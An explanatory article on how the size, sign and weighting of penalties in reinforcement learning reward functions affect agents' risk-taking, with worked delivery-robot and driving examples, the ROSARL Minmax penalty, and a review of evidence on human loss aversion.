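# Asymmetric Penalties in Reward Design: Does Weighting Harm More Heavily Make AI Agents Avoid It?

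## Rewards, penalties and what makes them unequal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. At each step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. A designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that assigns these numbers, and must decide how many points to subtract for any damage the agent could do. Many designers subtract more for a harm than they add for a success, and some support this choice by noting that people also give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

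### A robot and a vase

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a house, and its route passes a vase in the hallway. On each run it either sets out or waits. A delivery earns 10 and waiting earns 0. Breaking the vase loses L and ends the run, so the parcel is not delivered.

The standard vocabulary fits this case easily. In the formal version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give, the environment consists of states (where the robot and the vase are), actions, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another. The reward function attaches a number to each such transition. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it gives, for every state, the probability of each action. "Set out if the hallway is lit, otherwise wait" is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards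 over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if its expected return, the average over all possible random outcomes, is at least as high as any other policy's. More than one policy may be optimal.

The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) give the usual reasons for discounting. People prefer a reward sooner rather than later, each step might be the last (γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of that), and the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting shrinks later harms as well as later rewards. Suppose the robot leaves a parcel leaning against the vase, the vase falls 20 steps later, and L is 80. With γ = 0.9, the breakage weighs 0.9²⁰ × 80, or just under 10, when the robot puts the parcel down. The runs in the rest of this section are short, and γ is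 1 unless stated otherwise.

Now let L be 80 and let the hallway carry a 10% risk of breakage. Setting out has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, while waiting has a return of 0. The optimal policy is therefore to set out, and it breaks a vase on one run in ten. Waiting would become optimal only if L were greater than 90.

### Why the minus sign settles nothing

If we add 80 to every outcome, a delivery earns 90, waiting earns 80 and a broken vase earns 0. Setting out has an expected return of 81 against 80 for waiting, the same margin as before, so the best policy is unchanged even though the reward function no longer contains a negative number. If we instead subtract 10 from the original figures, a delivery earns 0 and the robot gets −10 for standing still. The broken vase is a penalty in all of these versions because the robot could have had more by waiting. The penalty ratio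 λ, the size of the penalty divided by the reward for success, is 8 in each version if both are measured from waiting. Dividing the raw numbers gives 0 when 80 is added and is undefined when 10 is subtracted.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies either, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that number. Rewards of 10 and −80 therefore describe the same task as rewards of 1 and −8. Knowing that a driving agent loses 100 for a collision is of little use without also knowing what it earns for arriving.

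This holds for the best policy, which agents in training rarely follow exactly. Skalse and colleagues also consider the Boltzmann-rational policy, a standard model of an imperfect agent. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage (its expected return compared with that of the best action) and β sets how strongly the policy favours actions with a higher advantage. With β = 1 and a margin of 1 in favour of setting out, the robot sets out 73% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the ranking of the options unchanged but raises the margin to 10, and the robot then waits only about once in 22,000 runs.

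Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models, removes the scale of rewards. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that read very large images, proves that scaling and shifting all the rewards in a group leaves the result unchanged. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that four such transformations, tested on frozen groups of answers, made no systematic difference to the training coefficients.

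This means that the size of the penalty L sometimes makes no difference. If a group of eight robot runs holds six deliveries and two breakages, the deliveries come out at about +0.58 and the breakages at about −1.73, whether the penalty for a breakage is 8, 80 or 8,000. The size of L matters only when some run in the group earns a third amount, for instance by waiting. Rescaling also cancels out only when it applies equally to all rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) deals with objectives that add up several reward functions, where rescaling the parts separately does change which behaviour GRPO reinforces. A designer who sums a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and doubles one of them, therefore changes what the agent is trained to do.

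### When the agent decides how long the run lasts

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if every run has the same number of steps. In 50-step runs, for example, an extra 1 per step adds 50 to every policy's return. In a discounted task that never ends, the same change adds 1/(1 − γ) to each return.

Problems arise when the agent's own actions can end the episode. If we leave out the delivery reward for now, a robot penalized 1 point per step loses 30 points on the safe 30-step route to the door. An open stairwell is one step away, and going into it ends the run and adds a 20-point penalty.

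The safe route returns −30 and the stairwell −20, so the best policy is to go into the stairwell. The fall has a fairly large negative reward, but it is not a penalty relative to the safe route, which returns even less. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the safe route's return to 0 and the stairwell's to −19, which reverses the best choice. This happens because the safe route gains 30 points and the stairwell only 1, not because anyone decided that falling was worse than before. Adding 2 per step instead means that each ordinary step earns 1, so the robot does best by never arriving.

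Gao works through a fuller version in which a robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and one worth −1. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Gao varies only the reward for an ordinary step.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for good |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for +1 and take no risk of slipping into −1, even at the price of bumping into walls many times |
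| −0.04 | Take the safer route to +1, with a small risk left at two squares |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping |
| Below −1.6284 | From most squares head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |

The bad exit is worth −1 in every row, so a designer could not tell from that number alone whether the robot would avoid the exit or head straight for it.

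The minus sign does matter here, because a run earns zero reward after it ends, and the reward for each further step is weighed against that zero. The documentation of imitation, a software library for agents that learn from demonstrations or human feedback, warns that in two common test tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, an algorithm can solve the reward-learning problem by getting a single bit right, the sign of the reward. MountainCar ends when a car reaches a hilltop, and CartPole ends when a pole falls over. By default, the library blocks training on variable-length tasks for several of its algorithms.

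Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ of the state, without changing which policies are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that adding a constant c to every step is the special case in which Φ equals c/(γ − 1) in every state. For tasks that end, the guarantee needs a further condition, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the usual way to meet it is to make Φ zero in every terminal state. A nonzero constant Φ breaks that condition, so adding c to every step can change which policies are optimal. To restore the guarantee, the designer would have to add c/(1 − γ) to the robot's reward on the step that ends the run, which is the discounted total of the c's it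 would have received on that step and all later ones. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that amount is 100, five times the stairwell penalty.

### Three things called asymmetry

Even when the baseline and scale are fixed, "asymmetric" can describe three arrangements, and an argument for one gives little support to the others.

A penalty may be larger than a reward because the harm is worse than the success is good. If the vase is worth 80 pounds to its owner and a delivery is worth 10, then −80 and 10 accurately reflect what the two outcomes are worth. Provided the estimates are right, a robot that maximises expected return makes the trade its owner would make, which includes breaking the vase now and then. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposing money as the unit of reward for driving agents. They also suggest calculating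 the crash risk at which a reward function rates two options as equal and comparing it with the risk that people accept. Most of the published driving rewards they examined failed their tests of risk tolerance and of agreement with human preferences, so the crash penalty in a published reward function is poor evidence of how bad its designer thinks a crash is. The figure may not be the designer's own either, since *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 72 papers by Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), observes that finding the right values often falls to experts in the application.

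The imbalance can also come from the learning rule, with no change to the reward function. Many agents keep a running estimate V of what an action is worth. After each result, they correct V by a fraction, called the learning rate, of the prediction error, which is the result minus V. A rule from Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) has two learning rates, η₊ for results at least as good as expected and η₋ for worse ones. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents this rule as a model of human learners. Researchers have mostly used such rules to describe people. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) found that a related method fitted their subjects' choices significantly better than the standard one. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) applies the two rates to the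 weakened learning from good outcomes in depression.

Give the delivery robot an η₋ twice as large as η₊. Its estimate for setting out settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.9 × (10 − V) = 2 × 0.1 × (V + 80)

V comes to about −6.4, so the robot stays at home, although the true average is still 1. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that, in general, such estimates converge to an expectile, a kind of average that weighs shortfalls and surpluses unequally.

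In the example, this rule has the same effect as a heavier penalty for breaking vases, but it reacts to any result worse than expected. If the vase broke on every run, V would settle at −80, with no extra weight. If the robot had a harmless errand that gave a reward of 0 or 20 with equal chances, V would settle near 6.7, and the robot would choose a certain 8 instead. This kind of learning therefore supports a claim about avoiding uncertain results, which only partly overlaps with avoiding harm. Designers also cannot assume that learners will respond more strongly to bad surprises by default. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted two learning rates to the choices of a language model and of human participants, and both the model and the participants responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones. This is one study with simple choice tasks, but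 it gives some evidence against that assumption.

A designer may also add weight on purpose. Someone who values the vase at 80 may still write −240 into the reward function. The robot then gets some decisions wrong by the designer's own valuation. At a 10% risk, setting out scores 9 − 24 = −15, so the robot waits and gives up a run worth 9 − 8 = 1 on average. The extra weight has to be justified by something the valuation leaves out. The camera may catch only one breakage in three, in which case −240 per recorded breakage averages −80 per actual breakage, which makes up for the missed ones. The robot may underestimate the risk, or training may stop short of the best policy, so the designer may want a margin. Or the designer may have raised the penalty until the behaviour looked right, a practice that Knox and colleagues call trial-and-error reward design and warn against because its other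 consequences go unexamined.

None of these reasons can be checked from the reward function alone, because they depend on what training produces. To judge whether the added weight is worthwhile, we need to know whether a robot trained with −240 avoids vases more reliably than one trained with −80, including in houses it has never seen. We also need to know whether, and how much, the heavier penalty slows learning or increases missed deliveries and damage to things that carry no penalty.

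## How large a penalty must be to change the best choice

We first consider an agent that already maximises its expected return, leaving training for later. We can work out with simple arithmetic whether a penalty of 80 or 240 changes what this agent does. The answer depends on how likely the harm is and on what the agent could do instead.

### The risk an agent accepts

Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, success is worth G and harm costs L. The agent gets either the success or the harm, as in the first hallway, where a broken vase ended the run. If harm has probability p, acting is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is positive as long as

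p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk, the probability of harm below which acting has a higher expected reward than not acting. If L = λG, the tolerated risk is 1/(1 + λ), so it depends only on the penalty ratio λ. The robot with G = 10 and L = 80 has a tolerated risk of 11.1%, which is why it set out when the risk was 10%. Raising the penalty to 240 lowers the tolerated risk to 4%.

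Sometimes the harm doesn't prevent success, as when the robot knocks over the vase but still delivers the parcel. Acting is then worth G − pL, and the tolerated risk is 1/λ.

| Penalty ratio λ | Tolerated risk if harm cancels the success | Tolerated risk if the success still counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 30.8% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

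A common estimate is that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. An agent with that ratio still acts when its chance of doing harm is almost one in three, so the ratio has to be much higher for any harm that matters. For small risks, cutting the tolerated risk to a tenth requires a penalty about ten times as large. A designer who starts from an acceptable risk p can calculate the ratio as λ = (1 − p)/p. For example, a risk of one in a million requires a ratio of 999,999.

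These figures apply to a single decision. At λ = 99 the robot accepts a risk just under 1% each time it sets out, and after 100 runs at that risk, the chance that it has broken at least one vase is about 63%. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 runs, the designer has to limit the risk on each run to about 0.01%, which requires a λ close to 10,000. The same threshold applies to a language model that loses points for a wrong answer and gets zero for abstaining. It scores best if it answers only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + λ).

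The agent applies the threshold to its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. With a penalty of 240, a robot that mistakes a 5% risk for a 2% risk sets out, though it would have waited had it known the true risk. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use this dependence on beliefs in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent treats a large loss −L as possible, although no real reward falls below 0, so it becomes wary of untried schemes that might plausibly lead to that loss.

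### When there is a safer route

Agents usually have more options than acting and doing nothing. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut past the vase, which is worth 10 and carries a 2% chance of breakage, or a careful route, which takes longer, is worth 8 and carries a 0.1% chance. Waiting is worth 0. A breakage doesn't cancel the delivery, so the expected returns are

shortcut: 10 − 0.02L

careful route: 8 − 0.001L

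| Penalty L | Shortcut | Careful route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 7.95 | Shortcut |
| 105.3 | 7.89 | 7.89 | Tie |
| 500 | 0 | 7.5 | Careful route |
| 5,000 | −90 | 3 | Careful route |
| 10,000 | −190 | −2 | Wait |

The robot takes the careful route only if L is between about 105 and 8,000. It takes the shortcut if L is lower and delivers nothing if L is higher.

The lower edge comes from comparing the two routes. The shortcut gains 2 more and adds 1.9 percentage points of risk, so the penalty must be greater than 2/0.019. In general, to move an agent from a riskier option to a safer one, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward divided by the extra risk:

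L > (G₁ − G₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

Without the careful route, the robot would keep using the shortcut until L reached 500. A safer alternative therefore lowers the penalty the designer needs. The tolerated-risk formula is the special case where the alternative is to do nothing.

Here the two penalties from the previous section, 80 and 240, lead to different behaviour. At 80 the robot takes the shortcut and breaks a vase on one run in 50, while at 240 it takes the careful route and breaks one on one run in 1,000. If the vase really is worth 80, the shortcut is worth 8.4 on average and the careful route 7.92, so the owner loses an average of 0.48 per run by having the robot take the safer route.

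The window is wide in this example because the careful route is 20 times safer than the shortcut. If the careful route's risk were 1%, the window would run from 200 to 800. At 1.6% the window closes, because both routes then carry the same risk per point of reward. Above 1.6%, no penalty can make the robot choose the careful route, even if it is still less likely than the shortcut to break the vase.

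Errors in the robot's estimates also move the edges of the window. A penalty of 1,000 is well inside the original window, but a robot that overestimates the careful route's risk as 1% will wait, because 8 − 0.01 × 1,000 is negative. If the parcels were ten times as valuable, with the shortcut worth 100 and the careful route 80, the window would run from about 1,053 to 80,000, and the robot would take the shortcut again at a penalty of 500. That is the right choice if the vase is worth 500 to its owner, but not if the designer picked 500 because it made the robot careful during testing.

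### A penalty that works for any task

To find the window, the designer needs to know the reward and risk of every route. To avoid having to know the task rewards, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe whatever those rewards are. Here, a policy is safe if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, which may still be above zero.

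Their bounds on this penalty use two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, considering only policies that are sure to finish. The controllability C is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. The comparison has to leave out policies that choose at random between actions, because mixing two policies in different proportions could make the difference as small as we like. If task rewards per step lie between R_min and R_max, the unsafe outcome should have a reward below

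(R_min − R_max) × D / C

This applies the rule from the previous section to the worst case. A riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward, which is the full range of rewards on every step of the longest expected run. It adds at least C in extra risk. A penalty of (R_max − R_min) × D / C is therefore large enough for every case.

A four-state example with illustrative figures shows how this works. The robot starts in a hall, and the run ends either at the front door or with a broken vase. The robot can dash from the hall to the door in one step, with a 10% chance of breaking the vase. It can also step into a side room, where each step has a 50% chance of bringing it to the door and no chance of breaking the vase. This route takes three steps on average, one to enter the room and two to leave it.

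Task rewards lie between −1 and 0 per step, D is 3 and C is 0.1, so the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 3/0.1 = −30. Suppose dashing has a task reward of 0 and each step of the slow route has a reward of −1. With a penalty of P, the dash returns −0.1P and the slow route returns −3. The robot dashes until P exceeds 30, which exactly matches the formula for these rewards.

With other rewards, a smaller penalty is enough. If every step, including the dash, gives a reward of −1, the dash returns −0.9 − 0.1P and the slow route still returns −3, so the robot switches to the slow route once P exceeds 21.

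An earlier version of the theorem also claimed the converse, that if the unsafe reward is above the formula's value, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The chain contradicts this. When every step has a reward of −1, a penalty of 25 is milder than the formula's 30, but the dash then returns −3.4 and the robot still takes the safe route. If the slow route has a reward of 0 and the dash has a reward of −1, the robot chooses the slow route with no penalty at all. The converse holds only if "all task rewards" is changed to "some task rewards". Nangue Tasse and colleagues have since replaced the single exact value with a lower and an upper bound. They also prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every environment.

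The first half of the theorem also requires the range of task rewards to include zero. If the robot lost between 5 and 6 points at every step, the range would still be 1 wide and the formula would still give −30. But the slow route would lose at least 15 points on average, while a dash with a penalty of 31 would lose at most 8.5. The robot would dash because ending the run early avoids losing points on the remaining steps, which is also why the robot in the previous section went into the stairwell.

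In practice, the agent estimates a sufficient penalty from the state values it is learning and updates it as training continues, rather than calculating D and C in advance. Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested fixed penalties of different sizes in a small chain environment they designed. A penalty that was too small could leave the optimal policy unsafe, and one that was too large slowed learning.

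They then tested the learned penalty in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. The agent sometimes slips, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.5 across the tests. Without slips, a fairly small penalty minimized failures and still gave the highest returns. With more slipping, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer path, further from the lava. Failures still became more common as slipping increased, because the agent started next to the lava and no penalty could remove the risk of the first few steps.

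In another comparison, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles and hazards. They added the learned penalty to a standard training algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, and compared it with the plain algorithm and two constrained methods, which limit a measure of total unsafe behaviour instead of penalising it. They set that limit to zero, and note that earlier work usually allowed a high limit, such as 25. The three alternatives headed quickly for the goal in short runs, earning high returns but often colliding. The learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but gave lower returns. In a simpler task with a single pillar to avoid, adding noise to the robot's movements had little effect on its failures or returns.

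The experiments show that a penalty in the reward function can prevent collisions better than constrained methods do in practice, even when those methods have a limit of zero, but they don't show that the resulting trade-off is a good one. The Minmax penalty puts minimizing risk ahead of any amount of task reward, and the *ROSARL* poster describes its agents as solving the task when doing so does not compromise safety. If waiting counts as a safe way to end the run, the delivery robot's lowest-risk policy is to wait, so a Minmax penalty would put L above the window and the robot would deliver nothing.

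The method is also narrower than the delivery example because it covers only harms that end the run. It doesn't apply directly to a robot that breaks a vase and carries on, and it would give a broken vase and an injured child the same penalty. The researchers suggest giving different weights to different unsafe states, but a lighter weight would fall below the penalty their theorem requires.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This adds no settings for the designer to tune, and the paper reports that agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks.

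Because the new rule doesn't divide by C, its effect is less clear when two options differ only slightly in risk. In the four-state chain, where each step gives a reward of −1, the exact values for the slow route are −3 in the hall, −2 in the side room and 0 at the door, a range of 3. With a penalty of 3, the robot would still dash, because dashing is worth −1.2 and the slow route −3. The learned penalty may end up well above 3, because estimates during training vary more widely than exact values and the penalties themselves can lower the lowest estimate. But it would have to exceed 21 to stop the robot from dashing.

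### Harm that comes later

A penalty must be larger if the harm comes long after the decision that made it unavoidable, because discounting shrinks delayed penalties. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian for braking to prevent a collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within H steps, whatever the agent does.

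In their setting, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays a cost K at every later step. They ask how large K must be to make every unsafe action worse than every safe one. After an unsafe action, the best the agent can hope for is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −K forever. After a safe action, it can always stay safe and get at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action is certain to be better if

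[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

K > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the table below shows how the required penalty grows. The last column converts the endless series of penalties into a single equivalent penalty at the moment of the violation.

| Steps until the harm, H | Required cost per step, K | Equivalent single penalty |
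|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

With a delay of ten steps, the penalty is small because it only has to cancel the reward the agent could collect in those steps. The formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so an unsafe action is certain to lead to harm, and a safe one leaves the agent able to avoid harm permanently. The formula therefore doesn't divide by a small risk. In the delivery example, by contrast, even the careful route sometimes breaks the vase.

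Thomas and colleagues built this formula into a training algorithm. The agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, and recalculates K from the highest and lowest rewards it has seen so far. They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to do so without touching the ground with its head. For the first three, they removed the usual constant reward for each step the robot stays upright, because losing that reward after a fall already acts as a penalty. The algorithm earned rewards competitive with those of several other safe-learning methods and committed fewer violations.

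Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result for environments without randomness in *Safe Value Functions*. If failure always comes within some fixed time of becoming unavoidable, then any penalty above some finite threshold, with no upper limit, makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever this is possible. Each of these policies is also the best of those that never fail.

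The delivery robot's window has an upper edge because every useful route carries some risk. If the robot must never fail, waiting is the only acceptable policy, and a penalty above 8,000 correctly selects it. A designer who would rather accept one breakage in 1,000 runs than have no deliveries must keep the penalty below 8,000. Massiani and colleagues show that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk. In the robot's case, the risk per run drops straight from 2% to 0.1% as L passes 105, so a designer who would accept an average of 1% cannot get it by adjusting L, except by setting L to exactly 105 and relying on how the robot breaks the tie.

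The required penalty also grows exponentially with the time to failure, and it grows faster the more heavily the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, a harm 50 steps away needs a penalty about 194 times as large as an immediate harm would. With γ = 0.99 the factor is only 1.65, although the penalty must then also outweigh later task rewards that count for more. For harms with a long delay, a designer may therefore do better to raise γ than to keep increasing the penalty.

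### Kilometres per collision

To test how much crash risk a driving reward function tolerates, Knox and colleagues use three imagined trips: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it crashes halfway there. They add up the rewards for each and look for the probability of success p at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked:

reward for staying parked = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

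They call this the indifference point. A car at that point completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip, so the distance driven per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

If we measure rewards relative to staying parked, p/(1 − p) equals the penalty ratio λ. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and a total of −90 for a trip that ends in a crash. On a 5-kilometre route, its indifference point is 9.5 × 5 = 47.5 kilometres per collision, so driving a car that crashed every 50 kilometres would still have a higher expected reward than leaving it parked.

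Knox and colleagues studied ten papers on autonomous driving in detail, and nine of them gave enough information for this test. In seven of those nine, the crash halfway had a higher total reward than staying parked. This can easily happen when a designer rewards progress. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route still ends with 400 points. Such a function has no meaningful indifference point, because setting out scores higher than staying parked even if a crash is certain.

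The other two functions ranked the three trips correctly but allowed far too many crashes. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions per kilometre for American drivers aged 16 or 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or about 74,000 times as often as the average driver of that age.

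These comparisons are rough because police records leave out minor bumps, the calculation ignores discounting, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't have to meet real-world standards. But these problems can't account for a gap as large as 2,000.

The formula can also be used to find the penalty ratio that meets a given safety target. A designer who wants at most one collision per 500,000 kilometres, on trips of 5 kilometres, needs a ratio of about 100,000. On a 500-metre training route, the same ratio allows up to one collision per 50,000 kilometres, because the trips are shorter. Valuing outcomes in money, as Knox and colleagues propose, leads to ratios of similar size or larger. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at 11.6 million dollars, which gives a ratio of 580,000 for a fatal crash if a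 ride is worth 20 dollars.

Ratios like these could stop an agent from ever learning to drive. A beginner that crashes on one trip in five does best to stay parked once λ exceeds 4, and it may then never start driving. Knox and colleagues argue that no single lenient weight solves this problem either, because the weight that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives.

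Suppose the designer sets λ just below 4 to keep the beginner on the road, and the agent improves until it crashes on only one trip in 1,000. It then discovers that cutting corners makes each completed trip worth 1% more but doubles its crash risk to two in 1,000. Cutting corners is worthwhile at λ = 4, and λ would have to be above about 9 to rule it out. As the agent improves, its remaining choices involve smaller risks, so the penalty has to increase to affect them.

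Knox and colleagues suggest beginning training with a light collision weight and gradually raising it to the level that reflects an acceptable risk on real roads. They treat the lighter weights as a temporary training aid, separate from the true reward function, which stays fixed. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that the full penalty doesn't initially make staying parked the best choice.

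## Loss aversion in people and whether agents should copy it

The driving examples needed penalty ratios in the hundreds of thousands, far above the 2.25 commonly given for people. That figure comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. Designers who cite human loss aversion are relying on this theory.

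### The value function

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total they end up with. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for the subjective value v of a change x:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

The 2.25 is the loss coefficient. Most papers call it λ, but we use λ for the penalty ratio. The exponent of 0.88 means that each additional unit matters a little less, so losing 200 feels less than twice as bad as losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students.

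We can value the first hallway gamble (10 for a delivery, −80 for a broken vase, a 10% risk) with this formula, taking waiting as the reference point:

0.9 × 10^0.88 − 0.1 × 2.25 × 80^0.88 = 6.8 − 10.6 = −3.8

A robot with this value function waits, although setting out has an expected return of 1. With a loss coefficient of 1, the sum would be +2.1 and the robot would set out. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, because people give small ones too much weight. We leave that out here.)

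The formula turns a penalty ratio of λ into 2.25 × λ^0.88. For the vase, the ratio rises from 8 to about 14, and the tolerated risk falls from 11.1% to 6.7%. But because the exponent is below 1, the formula lowers ratios above about 860. The ratio of 580,000 for a fatal crash falls to about 265,000, so a car with this value function would accept more than twice the original risk of killing someone. People also give extra weight to small probabilities, which counteracts this effect. A designer who copies only the value function therefore makes the agent more careful about moderate harms but less careful about the worst ones.

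The choice of reference point matters as much as the coefficient. Adding 80 to every outcome makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected return, but it turns every loss in the hallway into a smaller gain. The table shows the value of the same gamble from three reference points.

| Outcome that counts as zero | Value of setting out | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −3.8 | 0 | Wait |
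| A broken vase | 47.2 | 47.3 | Wait, by a hair |
| A delivery | −11.8 | −17.1 | Set out |

In the last row the robot treats an undelivered parcel as a loss. Waiting is then a certain loss, while setting out offers a 90% chance of losing nothing, so the robot takes the risk. Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern in people, who tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains and seek it when choosing among losses. They named it the reflection effect. Someone with the value function above would take a certain gain of 460 over an even chance of gaining 1,000, but would rather face an even chance of losing 1,000 than lose 460 for certain.

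### How firm the coefficient is

The largest survey of the evidence, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), found a mean coefficient of 1.955, slightly below the original figure. It drew on 607 estimates from 150 articles, and the 95% interval was 1.820 to 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists earlier meta-analyses that found lower values. Neumann and Böckenholt got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of consumers' brand choices. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles with money.

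A mean of about 2 could still result from how experimenters set up the gambles. Walasek and Stewart tested this in 2015 by changing the range of amounts on offer. When possible gains ran up to $40 and possible losses only to $20, their subjects looked loss averse. The effect disappeared when both ran up to $20, and it reversed when losses ran higher than gains. They suggest that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the others they have seen. In the first setup, a $20 loss was the largest possible loss, but a $20 gain was only in the middle of the range, so the loss would seem larger. Many experiments offer larger gains than losses because otherwise hardly anyone would accept a bet, and this alone could produce a coefficient above 1.

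*Loss aversion is not robust* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2025) re-examines the meta-analytic evidence. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, cites it for the finding that the estimate depends on the range of gains and losses. Chen reads Brown and colleagues as finding the same, but in their own summary Brown and colleagues report that few features of study design correlate substantially with the mean estimate. The two meta-analyses therefore seem to disagree about how much the design matters, and I would not treat 1.955 as a constant of human nature just because its interval is narrow.

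Researchers also disagree about what the older experiments measured. People given a mug tend to keep it when offered chocolate, and vice versa. Loss aversion explains this as a reluctance to give something up. Gal and Rucker argued in 2018 that inertia explains it equally well, since keeping what one has requires no decision. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, thinks the evidence from risky bets may be better, but that it shows an effect that depends on what counts as the status quo and whether the stakes are material. Yechiam (2018) argues that researchers over-interpreted much of the early evidence. Collins quotes him in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption* as saying that the 1979 paper argued strongly for loss aversion without reporting any experiments to support it.

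Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues replied to the critics in 2020 with five samples that showed loss aversion, though its strength varied with the person and the circumstances. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 study by Zeif and Yechiam, who got the same result with the original method. But in five further studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small amounts when they presented equal ranges of gains and losses in random order.

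Both sides can accept that people often weigh large losses more heavily than equal gains. But this gives a designer little support for any particular penalty weight, because the coefficient varies with the stakes and the method, and about a quarter of people in laboratory samples weigh gains more heavily than losses. Even if the coefficient were exactly 2.25, it would describe how people feel about losing their own money, not how bad a collision is for the pedestrian.

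### The argument from survival

A better argument for copying loss aversion is that it probably evolved because it helped animals survive. An animal with almost no reserves can die if it loses a day's food, but it gains little from an extra day's food that it can't store. Kahneman suggested that organisms that treat threats as more urgent than opportunities are more likely to survive and reproduce. If people's loss aversion evolved this way, a similar bias might protect an artificial agent that can also fail in ways it can't undo.

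The animal needs a rule of thumb because it can't work out how today's loss affects its chances next month. The analogy is imperfect because an agent that plans ahead can do this, at least in principle. Chen's paper is about what such an agent would do without any built-in bias.

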